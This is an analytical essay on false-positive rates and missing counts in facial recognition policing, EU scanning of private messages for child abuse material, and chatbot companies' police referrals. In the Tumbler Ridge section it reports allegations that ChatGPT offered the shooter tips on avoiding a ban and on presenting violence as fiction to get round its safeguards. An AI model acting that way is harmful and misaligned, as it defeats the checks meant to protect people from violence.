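Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the Met has not published. The Black share of London's population is the wrong comparison because the Met doesn't place its cameras at random. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* reports that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a higher-than-average Black population, including parts of Croydon (40%), Haringey (36%) and Lewisham (34%).

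If 40% of the people scanned were Black, and the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts falling on Black people would be about 1.2%, which is significant by the usual 5% standard. The 40% figure is probably too high, since the Met also used its cameras in areas with fewer Black residents. The result would stay significant until the Black share of people scanned reached nearly half. The sample is small, as the force says, but a large difference can still be detected in a small sample. The Met's reply would be more convincing if the force had stated the share it assumed.

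On the same 40% assumption, the error rate would be about one in 157,000 for Black people and one in 944,000 for everyone else. Both rates are low, but the first is six times the second. Because this is based on only ten errors, the true ratio could easily be much smaller or larger.

Even a real difference could come from the makeup of the watchlist rather than from software that is worse at recognising Black faces. Most false matches are probably between people who look alike, often of the same ethnicity. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it, and so to be wrongly flagged, even if the software is equally accurate for every pair of faces. The cause matters to an engineer trying to fix the problem, but a wrongful stop does the same harm whatever the cause.

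Three counts by ethnicity would largely settle the matter:

- faces scanned, which would give each group's false positive rate
- entries on the watchlist, which would help to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the list
- correct alerts, which would give the share of each group's alerts that are false

If Black people accounted for 80% of all alerts as well as 80% of false ones, the same share of alerts would be false for Black people as for everyone else. Officers could then rely equally on alerts about either group, but Black passers-by might still be several times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

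The first count is the hardest to get because the system deletes unmatched faces, and the police would have good reasons not to record the ethnicity of everyone who walks past. Observers could estimate it by sampling passers-by at each deployment. The Met could also publish the ethnicity of the 17 people falsely flagged in 2026, which would raise the sample of falsely flagged people from 10 to 27.

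The Met's second argument is that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software independently. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites the laboratory's finding that the system is accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. A controlled test is the right way to compare groups because the testers know who everyone is, but it doesn't show which groups walk past the cameras or appear on the Met's lists. The result also applies only to the thresholds the Met uses. British Transport Police says it chose a threshold of 0.64 partly to reduce demographic bias, so a force that lowered its threshold to catch more people might treat groups less equally.

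### What the High Court decided

In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence. The system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

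His case shows that a brief stop can be frightening and that errors are not spread evenly, which the annual totals can hide. Someone who closely resembles a listed person may be flagged again whenever he passes the cameras, so his own risk may be far higher than the average rate of one in 315,000.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The force revised its policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement over his original claim. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy under the European Convention on Human Rights, citing their rights to private life, free expression and assembly. They accepted that the police may use the technology but argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use it and whom to look for. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, gave evidence for them about how much of London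 the policy's criteria covered, which they used to argue that the police could choose virtually any busy area.

On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey ruled for the Met. The legal test was whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. LBC reports that they held it was, because people can foresee, to a reasonable degree, when the police will use the cameras and what may happen if they walk past. They also said that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to the news report *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*.

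The court did not decide whether scanning three million faces to make 962 arrests is proportionate. Holgate and Farbey explain that the clarity of a policy is a separate question that comes first, and that the claimants chose not to raise proportionality. The error rates therefore could not have decided the case. The Court of Appeal did consider proportionality in *Bridges* (2020) but declined to add up the small intrusions on everyone scanned. Page argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the narrow framing of the new case left significant questions unanswered.

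Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, presented the judgment as confirmation that the force uses the technology lawfully and responsibly. He cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", apparently a slightly different period from the one in the annual report. His claim of lawfulness is fair as it applies to the policy. But a policy can be clear enough to be lawful and still allow a disproportionate deployment, for example at a place where hardly anyone on the watchlist is likely to pass.

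Big Brother Watch objects to the scanning itself as well as its mistakes, so a lower false positive rate would not be enough to satisfy the group. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), it says the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects, and it wants the police to stop using them until Parliament passes a law. Rowley wants Parliament to enable the technology without over-regulating it.

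Both sides can find support in opinion polls. The Met cites a survey in which 85% of Londoners backed using the cameras to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Jaffer describes a poll, commissioned by a company that sells facial verification, in which 70% supported some police use of facial recognition but two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people. More than half said the police should use it only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

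Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before. The government has consulted on a law to govern live facial recognition. The Met planned to put fixed cameras in Soho and the rest of the West End by the end of 2026. Judging by its register, the crowded West End may produce fewer alerts per face than Croydon or Brixton, because so many people in the West End are shoppers and tourists.

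## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Some email and messaging companies automatically check private messages for sexual images of children and for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Temporary European Union rules permit this and require companies and governments to publish counts. Those counts should make the scanning easier to judge than most monitoring, but companies calculate their error rates in different ways, and nobody has to report how much abuse the software misses.

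### Temporary rules since 2021

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. When it began to cover web-based email and messaging apps in December 2020, companies lost their legal basis for scanning messages. Lawmakers passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026, as described in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026). Parliament then rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exemption lapsed.

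The exemption returned in July. Rudl (2026), in *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch*, reports that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used an unusual procedural manoeuvre to get it through. The new exemption runs until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that it does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. Scanning remains voluntary, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo reported doing it in 2023 and 2024.

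### Known images, new images and grooming

To find known pictures, software computes a *hash*, a short numerical fingerprint, of each picture it scans and checks it against a list of hashes of pictures that analysts have confirmed as abuse. The main American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), has shared more than nine million hashes, according to *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026). Some hashes still match after someone crops or resizes the picture, but hash matching can't find a picture that isn't on the list.

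To find new pictures, companies use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples to score each picture. Grooming detectors score conversations similarly, using signs such as a large age difference, and pass suspicious ones to human moderators.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has reported on the exemption twice, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) and in a second report with the same title (2025). Both cite Thorn, an American organisation that makes scanning software, as saying that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning" a false positive rate of 0.1%. One figure does not imply the other, because precision also depends on the base rate. *Submission to the European Commission's post-adoption consultation* (2024), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, cites a press report that the tool misses one abuse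 image in five at this setting. With those error rates, precision is 99% only if about one in nine scanned pictures shows abuse.

In ordinary messages, abuse material is much rarer than that. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. If that were the base rate, the classifier's precision would be about 0.2%. The true base rate is probably higher, since Microsoft will have missed some material, but at ten times that rate, precision would still be only 2%.

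### What the companies counted

The temporary rules required each company to report how much data it scanned, how many cases it found, how many users complained, and the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. No company gave a separate ratio for each technology. Only LinkedIn said how many items from the EU it had scanned in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 ratios listed by the European Commission have little in common.

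| Company | Error ratio | What it counts as an error | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | hash matches that reviewers did not confirm | all hash matches |
| Yubo | 13% | flagged cases in which moderators took no action | all flagged cases |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | items restored after an appeal | all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | account restrictions reversed | appeals |
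| Microsoft | none | not enough data | not enough data |

Google and Yubo published the share of their alerts that were false. Google's figure covers known images and Yubo's covers new images and grooming, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to find new material. LinkedIn's 0% is not a rate, because it comes from dividing zero by zero.

Meta counts only the mistakes that a user appealed and the company then admitted. In 2022 it acted on 6.6 million items, users appealed about 29,000 of these decisions, and Meta restored 3,700 items. The European Commission reports this as 12.8% of appeals and 0.06% of all items. The true share of mistakes probably lies between the two. The 0.06% figure is too low because some innocent people never appeal, and 12.8% is probably too high because people who do appeal are more likely than others to be innocent.

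Critics of scanning have also mixed up denominators. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed 31 of 75 files the company had flagged. EDRi calls this a 59% error rate and concludes that the tools cannot be 99.9% accurate. EDRi is right that most of the alerts were wrong, but the 59% is a share of alerts, while Thorn's 0.1% is meant to be a share of harmless items. LinkedIn scanned about 8 million EU items in that period, so 44 wrong alerts amount to a false positive rate of about 0.0006%, well below 0.1%.

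Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the 2025 report selectively. His *Chat control evaluation report* includes Yubo's error rates of 13% and 20% but omits Google's and Meta's, as well as the Commission's statement that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm what the software flags. He argues that the software must be even less accurate than the error rates suggest, because they exclude the effect of human review. The Commission meant that the rates describe the software alone, before review removes some of its errors.

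Providers did not have to report how much abuse material their scans missed. Google told the Commission that it monitors misses, but neither report gives a figure, and the recitals of the July 2026 rules again call for figures on false positives but not on misses.

### One error in a trillion

Supporters of hash matching often quote a false positive rate of one in a trillion. Wilde points out that no published method supports this figure, and that the researcher Steinebach suspects it is partly a test result and partly a calculation. It is unclear who first applied the figure to hash matching in general, or what its denominator is.

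In 2021 Apple used the same number, one in a trillion, as the chance per year that a scanning system it later abandoned would wrongly flag a given account. That system would have raised an alert only after many matches in one account, so the error rate for a single picture could have been far higher. If the rate is instead one in a trillion per picture, someone who sends 10,000 pictures a year has a 1 in 100 million chance of a false match each year, 10,000 times Apple's figure.

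Both of the Commission's reports put the false positive rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hashing tool, at no more than one in 50 billion, which is 20 times the one-in-a-trillion figure. Their source is testimony to the US Congress in 2019 by Hany Farid, who helped to develop the tool. The estimate comes from testing, but outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the real list because they have no access to it. EDRi objects that Cloudflare, an internet company that uses PhotoDNA, found it fairly easy to force false matches. Farid's figure concerns accidental matches, so this doesn't refute it, but forced matches matter if someone wants to frame another person or flood the police with false reports.

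Accidental matches are unlikely to be the main source of error. Google's reviewers rejected 28 hash matches in 2023 and 2024. If Google's tools were as accurate as Farid says PhotoDNA is, Google would have had to scan 1.4 trillion items from EU users, or about 3,000 for every resident, to get 28 accidental matches. Google's tools may be less accurate than PhotoDNA, but some of the errors probably have human causes. An analyst may have put a legal picture on the list, or a picture may be illegal in the United States but legal in Europe.

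### Who is scanned and what is sought

Wilde argues that every scanning law combines two separate choices. The choice of whom to scan sets the base rate. Scanning everyone produces many false alerts, but better software, stricter thresholds and more reviewers can reduce them. The choice of what to look for determines whether anyone can establish an error rate. Engineers can test a hash tool against the list of known images, but they have no list of correct answers for new images. She concludes that lawmakers should not authorise a search whose accuracy nobody can establish in advance, even in principle.

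Wilde's point about base rates is well supported. LinkedIn found one abuse image among 24 million items from the EU in 2024, while Microsoft found one in every 370,000 items worldwide. Wilde also reports tests of classifiers by ZAC NRW, the cybercrime prosecutors of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. On material that police had seized from suspects, the classifiers had false positive rates of 5–7%, partly because the researchers had tuned them to miss as little as possible. Those rates may be acceptable in a police laboratory, but a rate of 5% on Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would mean 480 million false alerts a year.

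Her claim about new material is too strong, because people can judge a picture that isn't on any list. LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed 25 new images in 2021. A company could have trained analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged pictures. If they confirmed 870, precision would be 87%, give or take about two percentage points. Analysts make mistakes too, for example about a teenager's age, but a second analyst can check a sample of their decisions.

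Reviewing alerts can't reveal misses, though, just as it couldn't reveal the payments company's undetected fraudsters. If one picture in 370,000 shows abuse and the classifier misses a fifth of those that do, about one unflagged picture in 1.85 million is a miss. Staff would have to look through that many private pictures to expect to find one miss, and perhaps a hundred times as many to get a decent estimate. That would arguably be a worse intrusion than the scanning. Wilde is therefore nearly right about misses, but for practical and ethical reasons rather than logical ones.

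Two easier methods could partly measure what scanning misses. Engineers could test last year's classifier on confirmed images that investigators first found this year, which would be new to it. When police seize a phone, they could check whether its pictures had passed through a scanned service without raising an alert, much as a cancer registry reveals tumours that a mammogram missed. Both methods cover only abuse that someone eventually discovers, and offenders may change their behaviour in the meantime.

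Wilde supports her argument with work by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing on unseen species. They showed that a sample can indicate roughly how much remains unseen, but not what it is. Estimating an error rate requires only the amount. For hash matching, engineers can measure how often it misses altered copies of listed pictures, but not what share of all abuse material is missing from the list.

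Her practical proposal stands despite these objections. She wants the law to treat known and new material separately, and to require a credible plan for validating any tool that looks for new material before a company uses it. Such a plan makes sense only if some of the tool's errors can be measured.

### Right image, wrong person

Wilde reports, citing Markus Hartmann, the head of ZAC NRW, that prosecutors there declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hackers had taken over their accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. Software flagged the posts, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

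The software had identified the pictures correctly. If Google's reviewers had checked them, they would have confirmed every one, and the share of Google's alerts counted as false would have fallen. A hash identifies a picture, not who sent it or why. Someone may also receive an illegal picture unasked in a group chat, forward one in outrage, or lend their phone to the person who sends it. A more accurate hash tool would not protect any of these people. Precision can therefore be 99.5% when measured on pictures but much lower when measured on suspects.

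Nobody has published the denominator that would show how common such cases are. ZAC NRW's 13 child abuse prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, over 1,100 each, and the 2,300 cases are equivalent to 16% of that total. Germany as a whole recorded 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. If North Rhine-Westphalia received about a fifth of them, in line with its population, the 2,300 would be between 5% and 6% of its reports. Neither percentage is the share of referrals that were false, because the first compares different years and the second assumes that every referral came from NCMEC. But the 2,300 cases clearly took up a lot of a small team's time.

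Breyer cites a much higher error rate of 50–75%, which he attributes to German police and a former EU commissioner. But a report can be correct without leading to an investigation. NCMEC classed 51% of its reports in 2022 as "informational", either because they contained too little information for an investigation or because the picture had gone viral and many people had already reported it. Swedish authorities say that some reports describe conduct that is not a crime in Sweden.

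### Children found and leads lost

National governments had to count the reports they received, the children they identified and the offenders they convicted. Their figures for 2024 add up to 22,473 identified children. This total is weaker evidence for scanning than it looks, because Germany reported 19,344 of them and its figure may include cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Several other countries also counted children whom police had found by other means.

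A few countries supplied clearer figures. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found 25 in three years, or one for every 1,800 of the roughly 44,000 reports it received. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases that year. Over three years, Sweden received about 63,000 reports and recorded 232 convictions linked to NCMEC reports, a total that may rise as courts finish more cases.

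These low yields don't show that scanning is disproportionate. Rescuing one child from continuing abuse could justify handling 1,800 reports, depending on what happens to the people named in the other reports. Removing images also helps victims even when nobody is prosecuted. The European Commission cites studies which found that victims have a harder time recovering when images of their abuse keep circulating.

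Nobody knows how many of these children police would have found anyway, because no government has published that comparison. But police do lose many leads when scanning stops. Companies scanned less during a gap in the law in the months before the original exemption took effect in August 2021. NCMEC passed on about 556,000 reports concerning the EU in 2021 and 1.5 million in 2022, and the Commission attributes much of the increase to the end of the gap. In 2024 reports fell by about 30%, which NCMEC attributes partly to the spread of end-to-end encryption. The Commission also says that police often open cases solely because of a company's report.

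Child protection groups want the scanning to continue. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, believes matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. The paper also cites a coalition of child rights advocates that wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming.

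There is a good argument for scanning for more than known images. A known image often records abuse that ended years ago, whereas a new image or a grooming conversation may involve a child who is still in danger. Romania told the Commission that it had identified no Romanian victims because most of the material was already known internationally. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024. Its worldwide reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and newly generated images are not on any list of known material. Matching known images is the technology with the best-measured errors, but it is probably the least likely to lead police to a child they can still protect.

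The Commission reached the same conclusion on proportionality in both reports. It found the data "insufficient" for a definitive answer, rejected any numerical standard based on the number of children rescued, and said there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance, and he has a point, since missing data cannot count in favour of the scanning. The Commission also had no information on whether companies used the least intrusive technology available, which is central to the necessity step. But it did not rely only on missing data, because it also cited the thousands of children identified and the millions of images removed, although its own tables show how few of those children can be traced to scanning. The 2023 report also claimed more than two thousand convictions, but the 2025 conclusions omit that claim.

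EDRi also objects that if scanning is strictly necessary to protect children, the law should not let companies decide whether to do it. Supporters could respond by making scanning compulsory, which EDRi does not want.

### The permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Its draft would have covered encrypted messages, but Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, both later rejected that provision. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that a sixth round of negotiations in September 2026 ended without agreement on private chats.

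Parliament and the Council differ on both of Wilde's choices. According to Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*), Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular users, with a judge's permission and only for known material. The Council wants companies to remain free to scan everyone's unencrypted messages, and at least nine countries want the scanning to cover new images and grooming. Parliament's version would raise the base rate and use the most accurate tools, so it would flag far fewer innocent people. But it would rarely expose offenders who were not already suspected, and it would not find new images or grooming.

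Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December they had no deal and the protection of encrypted messages was again in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which chairs the Council, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted chats from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will still apply until April 2028.

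## Chatbot conversations and referrals to the police

Software that looks for known abuse images can check against a list, but AI companies that scan their users' conversations for planned violence have no such list. The same sentence could come from someone preparing an attack, writing a thriller or making a bad joke. Even afterwards it can be hard to tell whether an alert was right, because if the police stop someone in time, nobody learns whether he would have gone ahead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has begun to publish how many cases of possible violence it refers to the police, but it leaves out most of the counts for the other stages of the monitoring process.

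### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews conversations and refers some to the police. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and do, and flag anything that may break the rules. Cases also come from other people's reports, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Trained reviewers then examine the flagged conversation, its context and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most cases that lead to any action end with a ban or a similar penalty, which the user can appeal.

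In October, OpenAI announced two automatic steps that come earlier. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). The company has not defined the warning signs it looks for.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains less about when it contacts the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that the company's policies cover what it may do, but not who decides, how fast or by what standard. Google's long-standing policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy applies to all Google's services and doesn't set a threshold for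 reporting users of its chatbot, Gemini.

Brinsa describes two of Anthropic's referrals. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Six weeks later a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her on a felony charge. She said she used Claude as a diary.

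Both alerts were right if the aim is to find people who write threats, but perhaps neither was if the aim is to find people who mean them. A reviewer could hardly have known whether the threats were meant, so it would be unfair to call either referral careless. But any figure for the precision of such referrals will depend heavily on which aim the company uses to define a correct referral. The August case also shows how loosely a company can apply the idea of an emergency, since more than three days is a long time to wait if a risk is imminent.

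### Tumbler Ridge

In 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the same user, aged 18, carried out a mass shooting at the town's secondary school.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, and the company loosened its criteria for referrals. It now says the criteria are flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time. The ban may have achieved little. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says ChatGPT reportedly offered tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) says the magazine *Mother Jones* also alleged that ChatGPT advised the attacker to get round its safeguards by presenting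 violent scenarios as fiction, but that the magazine's article does not describe its sources.

In this case, OpenAI had flagged the account and judged the conversations serious enough for a ban, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The failure came at the last step, when the company decided whether to refer the user to the police.

One case cannot show whether the old threshold was too strict. That depends on how many other users OpenAI had banned for similar conversations without reporting them. If there were 10 such users, including the attacker, and the others were harmless, reporting them all would have had a precision of 10%. With 10,000 such users, it would have been 0.01%. The public hears only about the banned user who attacks a school. OpenAI could count the accounts it banned for similar conversations, at least roughly, but has not published a number.

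A single event is also weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Suppose this was the only attack in a year by someone whom OpenAI had banned but not reported. If such attacks occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for their average rate runs from about one every 40 years to about 5.6 a year.

The case also does not show that a referral would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have done with the information and whether the effect of their response would have lasted until February.

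A threshold can be too strict even when most of the cases below it are harmless. Suppose that preventing a school shooting does 1,000 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm. By the break-even formula from cancer screening, referrals are then worthwhile if more than one in 1,001 is right. If the police would prevent only one attack in five, the requirement rises to about one in 201. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have reported the user could well be right, but to support that view they need to estimate how many similar accounts there were, as well as cite the tragedy.

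### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The table below shows how much of the process from conversation to referral the announcement covers. It draws on *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which both list what the announcement left out.

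| Stage of the funnel | OpenAI's count for July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conversations scanned | not given |
| Conversations or accounts flagged | not given |
| Cases that reviewers read | not given |
| Accounts banned for violence | not given |
| Referrals to law enforcement | over 200 |
| Referrals by type, country or agency | not given |
| Arrests, charges and people cleared | not given |
| Attacks prevented | not given |

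OpenAI does publish exact figures on other matters. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house. It also lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The number of government requests does not show how often OpenAI contacted the authorities on its own initiative.

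If a billion people used ChatGPT in the third quarter, 200 referrals would be one for every five million users. That rate could be low because very few users plan violence, because the software misses most of those who do, or because reviewers report only the clearest cases. The total also doesn't show how many of the 200 people were dangerous, which could be all of them or only a handful.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and its announcement linked to two news stories as evidence. One is about a farmer in Brazil and the other is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, apparently Darren Zhou's. Police arrested both men before July, so neither referral seems to be among the 200.

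The outcome of the Brazilian case is in dispute. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that police in the state of Espírito Santo say the farmer's conversations over about two months pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. Police arrested him the day before he allegedly planned to kill his son, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son.

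His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts have also questioned such evidence and stressed the need to see whole conversations. The replies could matter a lot, for example if ChatGPT had been playing a part in a story. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes the man's release to delays in the investigation, so the release does not clear him. If OpenAI ever publishes outcomes, it will need a category for cases like this one, because leaving them out of the denominator could make precision look much higher or lower than it is.

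The fullest account of Zhou's case is IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening and harassing messages from him. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation. The Spanish news agency EFE calls this a conviction in *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, but under the plea deal the court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction on his record.

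The woman's screenshots are good evidence that the alert was correct, because they independently confirmed that Zhou was threatening her. They do not establish that he would have killed her. It is hard to say how much the referral added, since her screenshots might have supported a stalking charge on their own. If she would never have gone to the police, it may have added a great deal.

Two chosen cases, like the case studies in Anderson's review of bulk powers, can show that referrals sometimes work but not how often. OpenAI has promised to publish more in a Community Safety Report. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and new editions should follow every six months. OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo points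 out that the company has not promised to publish the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends or a breakdown of referrals by country.

The number of accounts that OpenAI banned for violence but did not report would also help outsiders judge its threshold for reporting accounts. A record of what the police concluded about each referral would give a first estimate of precision, even if the answer is often "unknown".

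### An invented example with a billion users

In a hypothetical example, a billion people use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A monitor scans each user's conversations once and flags 90% of the people who are planning violence and 0.1% of those who are not. Reviewers read everything it flags. They refer to the police 95% of the flagged people who are planning violence and 1% of the flagged people who are not.

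| Stage | Planning violence | Everyone else | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred by reviewers | 855 | about 10,000 | 7.9% |

The last column is the base rate in the first row and the precision in the other two. The share of people planning violence rises from one in a million among all users to about one in 1,100 among those the monitor flags, and to about one in 13 among those the reviewers refer to the police. This means 92% of the people reported to the police are harmless, even though the company could describe the whole process as 99.999% accurate because it makes only about 10,145 mistakes among a billion users. The process also misses 145 of the people planning violence, because the monitor fails to flag 100 and the reviewers dismiss 45.

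The result depends heavily on the number of people who plan violence, which nobody knows. The precision of referrals would be 0.85% if there were 100 such people instead of 1,000, and 46% if there were 10,000.

OpenAI evidently reports far fewer people than this imaginary company. If a thousand ChatGPT users were planning violence in the third quarter, its roughly 200 referrals would cover only about a fifth of them, even if every referral was right. So either such users are much rarer than in the example, or OpenAI fails to report most of them.

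Reading a million flagged cases at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for some 46 people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier statement of its policy, describes its reviewers as "a small team". According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the team cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Hurried reviewers may dismiss more real threats, or refer more doubtful cases to the police to be safe.

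The example also assumes that the reviewers misjudge only 1% of the harmless people the monitor flags. They might do that well on randomly chosen conversations, but they review the million harmless people whose conversations look most like planning. Violent fiction, revenge fantasies and threats made in anger can look like planning to a reviewer for the same reasons that they trigger the monitor. If the reviewers misjudge 10% of these people, they report about 100,000 harmless people, and precision falls from 7.9% to 0.85%. A company that tested its reviewers on random conversations would not detect this higher error rate.

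Monitoring may also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, as it could at the payments company. With four checks a year, reviewers would read the conversations of nearly four million harmless people if the errors were independent. If the errors fell on the same people every time, reviewers would read the conversations of the same million harmless people, probably including many crime writers, four times each.

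False alerts can also cluster. After a mass shooting, many harmless people ask a chatbot about it, so a large share of the year's false alerts could arrive in one week and delay the review of a real threat.

### Being read, banned or visited

Each response to a flagged conversation has its own break-even precision, as a biopsy and surgery do. Suppose, again with invented weights, that preventing an attack is worth 10,000 units, and that the harm to a harmless person is 1 unit when a stranger reads their conversation, 20 when they lose their account, 500 when the police visit and 5,000 when they spend several weeks in custody. Suppose also that a correct ban is worth only 100 units, because the user can often open another account.

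| Consequence | Harm when wrong | Benefit when right | Break-even precision | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the conversation | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Ban | 20 | 100 | 17% | 7.9% |
| Police visit | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Weeks in custody | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | 7.9% |

The precision for the last three rows assumes that the company bans everyone it reports and that the police act on the report alone. With these weights, the police should visit the people reported to them but should not lock anyone up without more evidence. If the reviewers share the monitor's mistakes, so that precision is 0.85%, visits also do more harm than good.

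In this example, a ban does much less harm than a police visit but needs higher precision, because it is so unlikely to stop an attack. But OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, and someone who writes a threat as a joke may have broken them. A ban can therefore be correct as a punishment for the message even if it protects no one. Companies that report the accuracy of their bans should state which purpose they mean.

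Mild harms can add up when they affect many people. Leaving bans aside, the example's million needless readings do 1 million units of harm and its 10,000 needless visits do 5 million. The benefit of the referrals is 8.55 million units if the police prevent all 855 attacks, but it is smaller than the harm if they prevent fewer than about 600. A table of break-even points for separate steps does not show this, because each point is calculated as if all the later steps succeed.

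ChatGPT's automatic ending of chats would have lower precision than referrals if no reviewer checked the chats first. At the example's precision of 0.09%, the software would interrupt about 1,100 harmless people for every person planning violence. Most of them would find this a minor nuisance, but it might be worse for someone in distress who had nobody else to talk to.

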